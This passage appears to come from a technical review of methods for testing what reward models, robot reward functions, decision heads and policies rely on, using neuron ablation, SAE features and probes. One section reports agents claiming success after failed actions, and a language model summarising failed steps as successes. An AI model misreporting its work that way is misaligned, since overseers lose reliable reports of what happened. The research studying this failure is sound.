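Shinoda and colleagues call their method CIRM (Causal Intervention for Reward Models). It covers five attributes: length in characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text, and the share of the response's words that appear in the prompt. For each attribute, they computed the rank correlation between the attribute and each neuron's activation at the last token, using 500 examples from RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs. They selected the k neurons with the highest correlations and the k with the lowest, choosing k for each attribute on the same 500 examples. When scoring a new response, CIRM replaces the selected activations with their medians, so that each of these neurons has the same activation for every response.

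The researchers edited 1,900 of the 2.2 million neurons in one reward model, FsfairX, including 1,000 for length. In GRM, a smaller reward model, they edited 21,500 of 1.2 million, including 10,000 for length. With so many neurons, some will correlate with an attribute by chance. Among 2.2 million independent neurons unrelated to length, about 500 would still have a correlation above 0.16 with it on 500 responses. Checking the selected neurons on new responses would show how many really track the attribute.

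The table shows FsfairX's accuracy on pairs where the better response is longer and on pairs where it is shorter. The length penalty subtracts 0.001 per character from the score. The last row uses the calibration method of Huang and colleagues.

| FsfairX on RewardBench | Better response is longer (%) | Better response is shorter (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 95.14 | 77.93 | 17.2 |
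| CIRM | 95.25 | 78.02 | 17.2 |
| Length penalty | 93.45 | 85.12 | 8.3 |
| Length calibration | 93.45 | 85.95 | 7.5 |

The percentages in the third column are consistent with a set of 1,210 pairs. If so, CIRM changed the number of correct choices by one. The length penalty halved the difference between the two columns, so the test can detect a reduced preference for length. The neurons that best track length therefore accounted for little of FsfairX's dependence on it. Other neurons may carry the same information, or the score may depend on neurons that track length less closely.

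A larger test gave the same result. Shinoda and colleagues had each reward model pick the best and worst of five responses to about 60,000 prompts. FsfairX's best pick was longer than its worst 63.2 per cent of the time before the edit and 63.4 per cent after it. For GRM, the figure fell from 54.9 to 51.7 per cent. The edit to GRM was much larger, which may explain the difference, but fixing 21,500 neurons chosen at random might also have weakened its preferences. The paper compares CIRM with length corrections but not with an edit to random neurons.

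The researchers then trained language models on these choices with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of responses without reinforcement learning. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on FsfairX's choices, CIRM raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 49.7 to 51.2 per cent and the length-adjusted win rate from 37.8 to 39.5. The length penalty raised the length-adjusted rate further, to 44.0, but lowered the ordinary win rate to 46.9. Gemma-2-9B also improved on both measures with CIRM. Shinoda and colleagues conclude that penalties overcorrect, and that CIRM avoids this trade-off by editing only the necessary neurons.

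For FsfairX, an edit that barely changes the preference for length would also avoid the trade-off. Such an edit would not explain the gain in win rate, but variation between training runs is a plausible explanation. When the researchers left the 100 neurons for exclamation marks unedited, the length-adjusted win rate fell from 39.5 to 37.1 per cent, a bigger change than the whole intervention produced.

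### Neurons for helpfulness and harmlessness

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons with separate parts for helpfulness and harmlessness. They started from six language models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, and trained each on helpfulness, on harmlessness and on both, with three random seeds for each.

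Tanwar and Atanasova then selected the 10 per cent of feed-forward neurons with the highest average activation on the data for each objective, and set their activations to zero. In the harmlessness models, ablating the harmlessness neurons lowered accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 12 points on average. In the helpfulness models, ablating the helpfulness neurons lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points. In both cases, average accuracy on the other kind of task rose. They infer that each set of neurons promotes one objective and suppresses the other.

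Results on individual tasks suggest another possibility. In each task in the next table, the reward model chooses between two responses, so guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy.

| Accuracy before and after ablation (%) | Harmlessness models | Helpfulness models |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing offensive requests | 99.0, 71.6 | 18.7, 35.1 |
| Answering harmless requests that look dangerous | 5.8, 32.8 | 91.4, 70.1 |
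| Ordinary instructions (AlpacaEval Hard) | 15.9, 34.3 | 95.6, 74.0 |
| Adversarial instructions (LLMBar Neighbor) | 74.3, 62.3 | 23.5, 31.1 |

All eight results moved towards 50 per cent, most of them about halfway. This could happen if the ablation removed a preference for refusing or complying, or if it simply made the scores noisier. The results on the adversarial tasks fit both explanations. These tasks include wrong answers that look helpful, and the helpfulness models did worse than chance on them, so even random damage could improve accuracy. Ablation also moved the scores of both preferred and rejected responses closer to zero.

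The averages combine very different results from different models. Ablating harmlessness neurons lowered the largest SmolLM2 model's performance on harmlessness tasks by 24.5 points but had almost no effect on GPT-2 Large.

### Shared neurons and better controls

The models trained on both objectives provide clearer evidence. Tanwar and Anatasova divided the neurons they had selected into three groups (harmlessness only, helpfulness only, and both) and ablated each group separately. Ablating the neurons selected for both lowered average accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Ablating either of the other groups lowered average accuracy by at most 1.2 points, but the effect was larger on some individual tasks.

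| Accuracy of the combined models (%) | Unedited | Shared neurons ablated | Harmlessness-only neurons ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing dangerous requests | 43.6 | 42.0 | 37.7 |
| Refusing offensive requests | 88.3 | 65.2 | 84.5 |
| XSTest prompts to refuse | 87.3 | 61.8 | 82.3 |
| XSTest prompts to answer | 62.3 | 56.5 | 68.5 |
| RM-Bench prompts to answer | 55.3 | 53.0 | 65.0 |

Ablating the harmlessness-only neurons lowered the models' accuracy on every refusal task in the table and raised it on both tasks that call for an answer. Three of the five results moved further from 50 per cent, which random damage would be unlikely to cause. These neurons probably support a preference for refusal, and the average change is small because the gains and losses cancel. Ablating the shared neurons had a larger effect, but it mostly moved accuracy towards 50 per cent, so general damage could explain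 much of it.

The selection method makes such damage likely because it picks neurons that are very active on the training data for an objective without checking whether they are just as active on other text. Tanwar and Atanasova report that about 50 per cent of all neurons on the helpfulness and harmlessness lists combined appear on both. For random lists with the same number of neurons in each layer, the overlap was 30 per cent. This control doesn't account for neurons that are active on almost any text. Comparing the lists with the neurons most active in the original language model on unrelated text would account for them.

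The study also ablated randomly chosen neurons as a baseline, and ablating the selected neurons had a larger effect. But setting a very active neuron to zero changes the activation more than setting a typical neuron to zero, whatever the neuron represents. A fairer baseline would use random neurons with similar average activations.

The choice of replacement value also matters when ablating a neuron. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 5 and always lies between 4.9 and 5.1. Setting it to zero shifts it by about 5, while setting it to its mean shifts it by at most 0.1. Both edits remove the information in its variation, but zero ablation also removes a constant that later layers may rely on. Mean ablation is therefore, in principle, a better test of whether the score uses that information. Shinoda and colleagues found that medians worked better than zeros.

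Tanwar and Atanasova chose zero ablation because their results with mean ablation varied too much. Some of those results are hard to explain as a loss of information. The combined SmolLM2-360M models were right on 68.5 per cent of validation pairs before ablation, but on only 6.7 per cent of the HH-RLHF test pairs after mean ablation. Losing information should bring accuracy close to 50 per cent. An error in the test, or ties counted as wrong answers, could explain such a low figure, so the comparison isn't a good reason to prefer zero ablation in general.

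Tanwar and Atanasova tested whether the shared neurons serve conflicting purposes by copying the neurons' activations into the combined models, first from the helpfulness models and then, separately, from the harmlessness models. They scored a task +1 if both swaps moved accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions and 0 if neither had an effect. The average score on harmlessness tasks was −0.50, compared with 0.38 for random neurons. On helpfulness tasks it was −0.04, compared with 0.09. The evidence for conflict comes almost entirely from the harmlessness tasks, and the score doesn't measure how large the opposing effects were.

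### Suppressing Markdown features

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used SAE features to reduce reward models' preference for Markdown formatting. They had GPT-4.1 mini write answers in Markdown and then strip the formatting symbols without changing the words. After filtering, they had 500 matched pairs, divided equally among code, mathematics, reasoning and chat.

SteerRM uses existing SAEs trained on the Llama-3.1-8B language model, which convert each layer's 4,096-number activation into 131,072 possible features. For each pair of plain and Markdown versions, it averages each feature's strength over the tokens and subtracts the plain version's average from the Markdown version's. It ranks features higher if this difference has a large mean and a small variance across pairs, and selects the top ten from the first ten layers. When scoring a response, it sets those features to zero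 and replaces the activation with the SAE's reconstruction.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on six Llama-based reward models with RM-Bench. The correct response has the more elaborate formatting in the benchmark's Easy split, the wrong response has it in the Hard split, and the two have the same format in the Normal split. The table gives averages over the six models.

| | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) |
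|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 88.1 | 74.2 | 46.2 |
| SteerRM | 83.0 | 73.1 | 53.5 |
| Average formatting difference subtracted | 41.7 | 52.1 | 60.8 |

The edit raised accuracy on the Hard split by 7.3 points on average, with gains between 3.4 and 10.3. It narrowed the accuracy gap between Easy and Hard by about 30 per cent, from 41.9 to 29.5 points. Accuracy on the Normal split fell by only one point, which suggests that the reward models could still judge content.

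For the last row of the table, Sun and colleagues subtracted the average activation difference between Markdown and plain text at each layer they edited. Average accuracy over the three splits fell to between 47.6 and 59.5 per cent, and they conclude that effective debiasing requires sparse features. But their subtraction doesn't properly erase the direction, because they also applied it to plain responses, which had no Markdown to remove, and repeated it at later layers, which the earlier edits had already affected. In the Skywork model, accuracy became 20.8 per cent on the Easy split and 81.5 on the Hard split, so the edit reversed the preference for formatting. Projecting out the direction or using LEACE would have been a fairer comparison.

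When Sun and colleagues suppressed the features selected on the Skywork model in the other five models, Hard accuracy rose in all of them. In the Tulu reward model, it rose from 33.9 to 62.3 per cent, but Normal accuracy fell from 73.8 to 63.4. The models all started from versions of the same Llama model, so they probably inherited similar ways of detecting Markdown. The effect still varied widely, so finding a feature in one reward model doesn't show how much another depends on it.

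Most of the 100 features with the highest selection scores were in layers 1 to 3. However, the search covered only the first ten layers, because the SAEs reconstructed later activations poorly, so it couldn't detect formatting features in later layers.

### Separating features from reconstruction error

SteerRM removes the selected features from an activation and replaces the rest with an imperfect reconstruction. Suppose h = (3, 1) and the score is h₁ + 2h₂. An SAE with b = 0 and feature directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives the features strengths of 2.5 and 0.8. The table shows the effect of removing the second feature.

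| Edit | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 5.0 |
| Reconstruction only | (2.5, 0.8) | 4.1 |
| Reconstruction without the second feature | (2.5, 0) | 2.5 |
| Original minus the second feature | (3, 0.2) | 3.4 |

The score in the third row is 2.5 lower than the original, but only 1.6 of that drop comes from removing the feature. The other 0.9 comes from reconstruction alone, which the reconstruction-only control measures by running the SAE without suppressing anything. This control should use the same layers and tokens as the main test.

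Another solution is to subtract only the selected feature's contribution, z·d, from the original activation, which leaves the reconstruction error in place. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) uses this method in its image experiments. In the example above, both methods give 1.6 because the score is linear. At an earlier layer, the two methods could give different scores because the later layers would receive different activations.

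Sun and colleagues measured how much SAE reconstruction alone changed the Skywork model's scores. In the first ten layers, the average absolute change was between 0.65 and 1.14, depending on the layer. If reconstruction changed the scores of both responses in a pair by the same amount, their order would stay the same. But an SAE may reconstruct Markdown symbols less accurately than ordinary words, and those errors could themselves weaken a preference for formatting. The errors could also accumulate, because SteerRM typically edits three to five layers.

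The paper does not report RM-Bench accuracy for reconstruction alone or for suppressing ten random features. A test that varied the number of matched pairs is a partial check for the Skywork model, because every version reconstructs activations but the selected features differ.

| Pairs used for selection | Features shared with the main version | Change on Easy (points) | Change on Normal | Change on Hard |
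|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 of 10 | −8.1 | −4.6 | +0.8 |
| 100 | 6 of 10 | −0.9 | +0.2 | +1.4 |
| 500 (main version) | 10 of 10 | −5.0 | −0.8 | +9.2 |
| 1,000 | 9 of 10 | −4.7 | −0.9 | +6.8 |

Reconstruction probably doesn't explain most of the 9.2-point gain, since the first two versions also reconstructed activations and gained little on the Hard split. This comparison is incomplete because different features may come from different layers, which would also change the reconstruction error. The results also contradict the paper's statement that performance with 100 pairs is comparable to the main version. Most of the gain on the Hard split seems to depend on a few features that were not found using the smaller sets of pairs.

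### Features in a safety reward model

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, trained an SAE on reward models for safety. To choose features, they compared each feature's total strength in preferred responses, a₊, with its total in rejected ones, a₋:

s = (a₊ − a₋) / (a₊ + a₋ + C).

The constant C stops rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o then rated the features with the largest positive or negative s for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32 that received the top rating. These ratings do not show conclusively what a feature represents. GPT-4o described the highest-ranked feature as capturing content that engages in or promotes harm, but its s was 0.59, so it was more active in the preferred responses. It may respond to refusals that mention the harmful request.

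In their main experiment, Shi and colleagues ranked training pairs by the strengths of these features, reversed the labels on the top 5 per cent and trained a new reward model. For the 1-billion-parameter model, accuracy on safety pairs fell from 92.3 to 71.8 per cent, while accuracy on chat pairs rose from 89.4 to 91.3. When GPT-4o-mini chose the pairs instead, safety accuracy fell only to 91.9 and chat accuracy fell to 76.8. The features are therefore a good way to find examples that teach a reward model about safety. But this experiment changes what a new model learns, so it doesn't show that the original model's score depends on the features.

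In a smaller experiment, multiplying the strength of one safety feature by five raised the scores of preferred responses by an average of 1.04 on 20 safety pairs and 0.02 on 20 chat pairs. The feature can therefore affect the score. The change on chat pairs was small mostly because the feature is inactive there, and multiplying zero by five has no effect. The change in the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores would be more informative. It would be zero if both scores rose by 1.04.

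*Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) selects SAE features in reward models for reasoning by comparing steps that exploit the reward with normal ones, then adjusts the score to remove those features' influence. Such comparisons can select features that track something other than the intended concept. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (Nagilla, Manta and Jameson, 2026) trained an SAE on a language model's reasoning and found features that separated high-reward attempts from low-reward ones, but these mostly tracked whether the solution was complete. Three surface cues (length, a closed reasoning section and a boxed final answer) separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.70. An auditor who suppressed such features and saw the score change might wrongly conclude that the reward model depends on reasoning quality.

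### Choosing control features

Random features are a weak control if most of them are inactive on the test inputs, because suppressing an inactive feature does nothing. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) used control features that were active about as often and as strongly as the selected ones. In one test on a language model, suppressing nine selected features reduced accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while suppressing matched control features left it at 93.6 per cent on average. The same kind of control would work for reward models, with the change in the score gap as the outcome.

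It also helps to compare an ablation's effect on the concept with its side effects. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) does this for a toy network by dividing the ablation's effect on the target feature by its effect on the other features. For a formatting feature in a reward model, one could measure how much the ablation changes the score gap in pairs that differ only in formatting, then divide that by the change in pairs that differ only in correctness. A ratio near 1 would suggest that the ablation damages the model generally.

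Finally, a feature may be partly a product of the particular SAE, since an SAE trained with a different random seed may divide the activations differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* matches features between two SAEs and compares the effects of ablating them. It sums the squared differences between the two effects over a set of inputs and divides by the sum of the first feature's squared effects. A match passes if the result is at most 0.25. If ablating a feature lowers a reward model's score by 1.0 on every response, and ablating its match lowers it by 0.5, the result is 0.25, so the match just passes. A failed match doesn't prove that the original effect was spurious, because the second SAE may have split the feature into several parts, so the paper also tests replacements made of several features.

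## Learned rewards for robots and games, and other scoring heads

In a simulated robot task or a game, the designer writes the true reward as a formula, which nobody can do for a chat response. Researchers can hide that formula from the learner, train a reward function, and check whether the learned function depends on the variables in the formula.

Related networks produce other outputs. A policy chooses actions, a value function predicts how much reward will follow, and a decision head gives a probability to each option on a fixed list. Probes work the same way on all of them, but a reliance test has to measure each network's own output.

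### Saliency maps and altered inputs

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, made an early attempt to inspect learned reward functions directly. They trained networks to predict the true reward from images, so the training data contained no human labelling errors. In one task, an agent on a small grid gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block and 0 otherwise. The learned reward function takes the grid before and after each move as input.

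The researchers first computed a saliency map, which shows how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel. The network responded mainly to the grid after the move. But the true rule needs the grid before the move as well, because the agent hides the goal block by covering it. The researchers guessed that the network had learned a shortcut, returning 0 if a goal block is visible after the move and 1 if none is.

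The researchers confirmed the guess by altering the inputs. When they deleted the goal block, the output was close to 1 instead of 0. When they added a second goal and put the agent on one of the two, the output was close to 0 instead of 1. With many goals on the grid, the output was a large negative number.

The wrong rule did not always produce a bad policy. On a new grid with two goals, the learned reward was about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative otherwise, so a policy trained on it did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. But if the grid contained an object that deleted all the goals, an agent trained on the learned reward would go to that object, which earns nothing under the true reward.

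They also studied Atari games, blurring parts of the screen to see which ones affected the learned reward. In Seaquest, the most important region was the score display, which changes at the moment the player earns a point. In Breakout, where the display updates one step late, it was the ball. Removing the display made the Seaquest reward much noisier and left the Breakout reward unchanged, so the difference they found by blurring was real.

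Testing the trained policies would not have shown which learned reward relied on the display. Without the display, policies trained on the learned reward lost 24 per cent of their return in Seaquest and 37 per cent in Breakout, although only the Seaquest reward had relied on it. Policies trained on the true Seaquest reward lost 47 per cent. An auditor who wants to know what a reward function relies on should therefore measure the function's output, and study the policy separately to find out whether that reliance matters.

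*Exploratory Not Explanatory* used counterfactual versions of Atari games to test claims based on saliency maps of the agents, which are policies. It concluded that the maps are better for exploring than for explaining. The same applies to gradients in a reward model.

### Distractor features in robot rewards

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied reward functions that, like reward models for text, are trained on comparisons. They recorded 324 attempts by a robot policy that was good at its task, with varying amounts of random action mixed in. They then used the true reward to label the better attempt in each of the 52,326 possible pairs. The inputs were named quantities such as joint angles, and the researchers knew which of them the true reward depended on.

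| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new pairs (%) | Success of a policy trained on the learned reward (%) | Success of a policy trained on the true reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6 | 10.0 | 82.7 |
| Feeding a person | 97.6 | 60.3 | 99.0 |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8 | 1.3 | 97.0 |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the policy trained on it higher than the successful policy. The failure therefore came from the reward function, not from poor optimisation.

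In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. The true reward ignores joint speed, but fast movement and high reward were slightly correlated in the training data, and the learned reward rose slightly with speed. Suppose it rises by 0.01 per unit of speed. If speeds in the training data vary by 5 units, speed changes any comparison by at most 0.05 and hardly affects accuracy. But a policy that spins at 300 units gains 3 in reward. A reward model for text could have a similar weakness if it adds a little reward for each list or compliment and the test responses contain only a few.

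When Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant inputs and retrained the reward function, the reaching policy improved greatly. The more of these inputs they left in, the worse the policy did. This shows that the irrelevant inputs made the learned reward worse, but the evidence comes from comparing different networks. A direct test of the original network would hold its speed inputs at a typical value while the policy trained.

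Removing distractors did not help in the feeding task, because the main error involved an input that the true reward does use. The robot was supposed to minimise the distance between the spoon and the person's mouth. Nearly all the recorded attempts approached from the front, and the learned reward relied on the signed difference in position rather than the distance. With the spoon at −10, in front of the mouth, the true reward for distance and a reward equal to the signed difference are both −10. With the spoon at +10, behind the head, the true reward is still −10, but the signed difference gives +10. The robot learned to move the spoon past the person's face.

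A reward function can use the right concept and still be wrong about how the reward depends on it. An auditor who edited only ordinary feeding attempts would find that moving the spoon closer to the mouth raises the score, as it should. The auditor would find the error only with edits that move the spoon past the mouth.

Leaving out a relevant input can be as harmful as adding distractors. In a separate feeding experiment, the policy's success rate fell from 97.3 to 4.0 per cent when the reward function could not observe the food. The reward function gave more weight to the spoon's position and to some irrelevant joint movements, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth after spilling its contents.

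The researchers also measured how far each learned reward was from the true one, using a distance that ignores differences that don't affect the best policy. A larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on inputs like the training data (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the states that policies reached during reinforcement learning (0.707 against 0.598). Tests of reliance therefore need examples from the optimised policy as well as from the preference data.

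*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of failure reward confusion. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) tries to prevent it by collecting a reason with each preference and training the network to align its representation of the behaviour with that reason. Unlike a preference label alone, a reason can separate two features that always occur together in the preferred behaviour. The reward functions trained this way showed significantly less confusion than the baselines.

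### A decision head that follows the record

An agent operating a phone has to decide when its task is finished. In *Claim Laundering*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) studied decision models built for choices like this. Such a model reads the goal, a record of the agent's actions and a text description of the current screen, then gives each available option a probability. The record can be wrong because the agent may report success even when a tap had no effect.

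The researchers built matched inputs from recordings of 245 Android apps. They varied whether the screen showed the result of the last action, whether the record listed that action, and whether the record contained a claim of success. They measured how each edit changed the logarithm of the probability of stopping, so an effect of 0.7 means the probability roughly doubles. The last two columns cover only inputs whose record contains a claim of success, where successful and failed steps differ only in the screen.

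| Model | Stops after a failed step that the record calls a success (%) | Effect of the successful screen | Effect of listing the action | Effect of claiming success | AUC of the output | AUC of a probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| decider-4b | 95 | 0.05 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Kev-4B | 96 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| decider-12b | 84 | 0.21 | 1.10 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Jev | 88 | 0.61 | 2.31 | 0.95 | 0.68 | – |

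Jev's weights are not public, so the researchers could not probe it. In decider-4b, listing an action that had failed roughly tripled the probability of stopping, while showing the successful screen raised it by about 5 per cent. The screen's small effect was not due to the probability already being close to 1, because listing the action could still more than double it.

A record written by a language model also misleads these models. The researchers showed a language model the screen before and after each of 200 failed steps and asked it to summarise the step. In 78 cases, the summary reported success. Three decision models then stopped in 77 to 94 per cent of the cases with a false summary, and in 26 to 48 per cent of those with an accurate one.

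A classifier trained only on the words on the screen had an AUC of 0.59. This figure is directly comparable with the probes' 0.74 to 0.79, because the classifier ignores the record and each screen appears with and without the claim. However, the classifier isn't given the goal, so it can't check whether the screen shows what the user wanted. A baseline given both the screen and the goal would be fairer. In the two smallest models of these families, the probes reached only 0.59 and 0.61 on the same kind of input, hardly better than the classifier.

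In the other two domains, a household simulator called ALFWorld and a shopping site called WebShop, the probes had an AUC of 1.00, but so did a text classifier. Failed actions in ALFWorld produce the message "Nothing happens", and the WebShop page shows that the required options are unselected. The probes therefore show only that the networks preserved obvious cues in the text.

The outputs in these domains are more informative. In ALFWorld, when the record claimed success, decider-4b's output separated failed from successful steps with an AUC of 0.96, yet the model moved on after 90 per cent of the failures. Its probability of moving on depended on the observation, but the record raised that probability so much that moving on was usually still the most likely option. Similarly, a reward model could lower an answer's score whenever it contains an error, yet still score a wrong answer that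 confidently claims success above a correct answer that makes no such claim.

The researchers traced the record's influence by patching the activation at the position where decider-4b produces its answer, one layer at a time. On phones, patching at layer 24 of 32 transferred 60 per cent of the screen's effect but only 25 per cent of the claim's. By layer 30, patching transferred 62 per cent of the claim's effect. Most of the screen's information therefore reached that position in earlier layers than most of the claim's. The larger decider-12b showed the same order.

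The patching used only pairs whose log probabilities differed by more than 0.2, while the screen's average effect in decider-4b was 0.05. The result for the screen therefore comes from unusual cases in which the screen mattered, and may not apply to the many others. The result also doesn't show that late layers erase what the probe reads. Patching only the probe's direction would be a more direct test.

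In ALFWorld, decider-4b normally moved on after 59 per cent of failed steps, with or without a success claim. Deleting the record's tokens from layer 12 onwards reduced this to 26 per cent. Deleting them from layer 20 had no effect, probably because later tokens already carried the same information.

Further training can make a decision head use information it had ignored. The researchers fine-tuned decider-4b on matched phone inputs and tested it on new apps. On inputs with a success claim, the AUC of its output rose from 0.50 to 0.84, and the rate of wrong stops fell from 91 to 47 per cent. The effect of the screen rose from 0.02 to 1.34, while the effect of the claim fell from 0.74 to 0.08. But the model still made wrong decisions after 91 per cent of claimed successes in ALFWorld and 100 per cent in WebShop. A repair to a reward model could be just as narrow, so researchers should test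 it on kinds of prompt that were absent from its training data.

The researchers also left the model unchanged and used a probe to block purchases after steps that seemed to have failed. When they made 30 per cent of option clicks fail, this raised the WebShop agent's success rate from 8.5 to 13.5 per cent. Blocking purchases at random at a similar rate lowered it to 4.5 per cent. The probe had been fitted to the agent's own records, and one fitted to the constructed examples instead lowered the success rate to 2.5 per cent. A separate check can still use information that a scoring head neglects, provided that the probe works on the inputs seen in use.

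Unlike a reward model, which scores each response separately, a decision head outputs probabilities that add up to 1, so an edit in these tests can make stopping more likely by lowering the scores of the alternatives. But the same conflict between what an agent reports and what happened arises when a reward model scores agents' transcripts, and the same matched inputs would show which of the two changes the score.

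### Concepts in a Hex-playing agent

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. The network has a policy output, which suggests moves, and a value output, which predicts who will win. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) studied a version trained to play Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. It compared probes for nine concepts with tests of whether the agent acts on those concepts.

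One concept is the bridge, a pattern that lets a player connect two pieces even if the opponent moves first. The probe had to detect it on boards with scattered pieces. In the behavioural test, the agent could win only by correctly answering an attack on the bridge. By the end of training, the agent could use the bridge and the other helpful patterns to win.

The agent did less well with dead cells, which cannot affect the result whoever fills them. Probes detected these cells less accurately, and the agent still played in them in 25 per cent of the tests. It may fail to recognise dead cells, or it may have no reason to avoid them when it will win anyway. The true reward in Hex depends only on winning, so even a perfect value function might not penalise a wasted move in a won position.

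During training, performance on the behavioural tests began to improve before probe accuracy did. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the search finds the winning moves first and the network then learns from the search. An agent can therefore seem to use a concept before a probe can find it in the network.

The study didn't edit the activations, so it can't show that the network's representation of a bridge caused the winning move. Also, all the positive tests involved stopping an opponent who was about to win, so an agent could pass by recognising that threat. For a value function, a better test would alter the pattern without altering the true chance of winning, then check whether the predicted value changes.

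### Policies with information they don't act on

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, studied robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction. Linear probes identified the kind of instruction, such as a correct or an empty one, with over 99 per cent accuracy. Yet in one group of tasks, the policy OpenVLA-OFT succeeded on 96 per cent with an empty instruction, compared with 100 per cent with the correct one.

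In another group, where the images left several goals possible, the empty instruction reduced success from 98 to 12 per cent, so the policy was relying on the instruction. Testing a reward model only on easy prompts could miss a similar dependence.

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) used tasks in which the researcher knows the exact state a policy should track. In one, a sequence of binary digits forms a number, and the policy earns a reward only if the final number is divisible by 7. The policy chooses about 80 per cent of the digits and the environment picks the rest at random. The state is the remainder when the number so far is divided by 7, and the policy must work it out from the digits.

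Allchin trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on this task with reinforcement learning. Several runs reached high rewards and then collapsed. The table gives rewards as a share of the best possible average. Random play earns 0.18 on this scale. A probe that guessed the state would have an accuracy between 0.14 and 0.20.

| Policy | Reward | Accuracy of a linear probe for the state |
|---|---|---|
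| Before training | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| One run at its best | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| The same run 15 updates later | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| A second run after collapse | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| A third run after collapse | 0.06 | 0.54 |

Both collapsed policies did worse than random play, although the state was still decodable. Most of this information was present before training, so finding it afterward is weak evidence of what the policies learned from the reward. Individual probe results also varied a lot. At another token in the second run, a linear probe scored 0.80 but a probe with a hidden layer scored 0.21. The more flexible probe should have been able to match the linear one, so it was probably fitted badly.

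A policy that earns low reward may still use the state, but badly. Allchin tested this with smaller networks on a task that rewards sequences ending in 101. These policies encoded the state but played far from optimally. Changing the activation along the state's direction produced the predicted action in 4 to 47 per cent of cases across five training runs, compared with 4 to 7 per cent for random directions of the same size. Only three of the five runs did better than random.

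Likewise, a reward model that often prefers wrong answers may still use the information about correctness that a probe detects.
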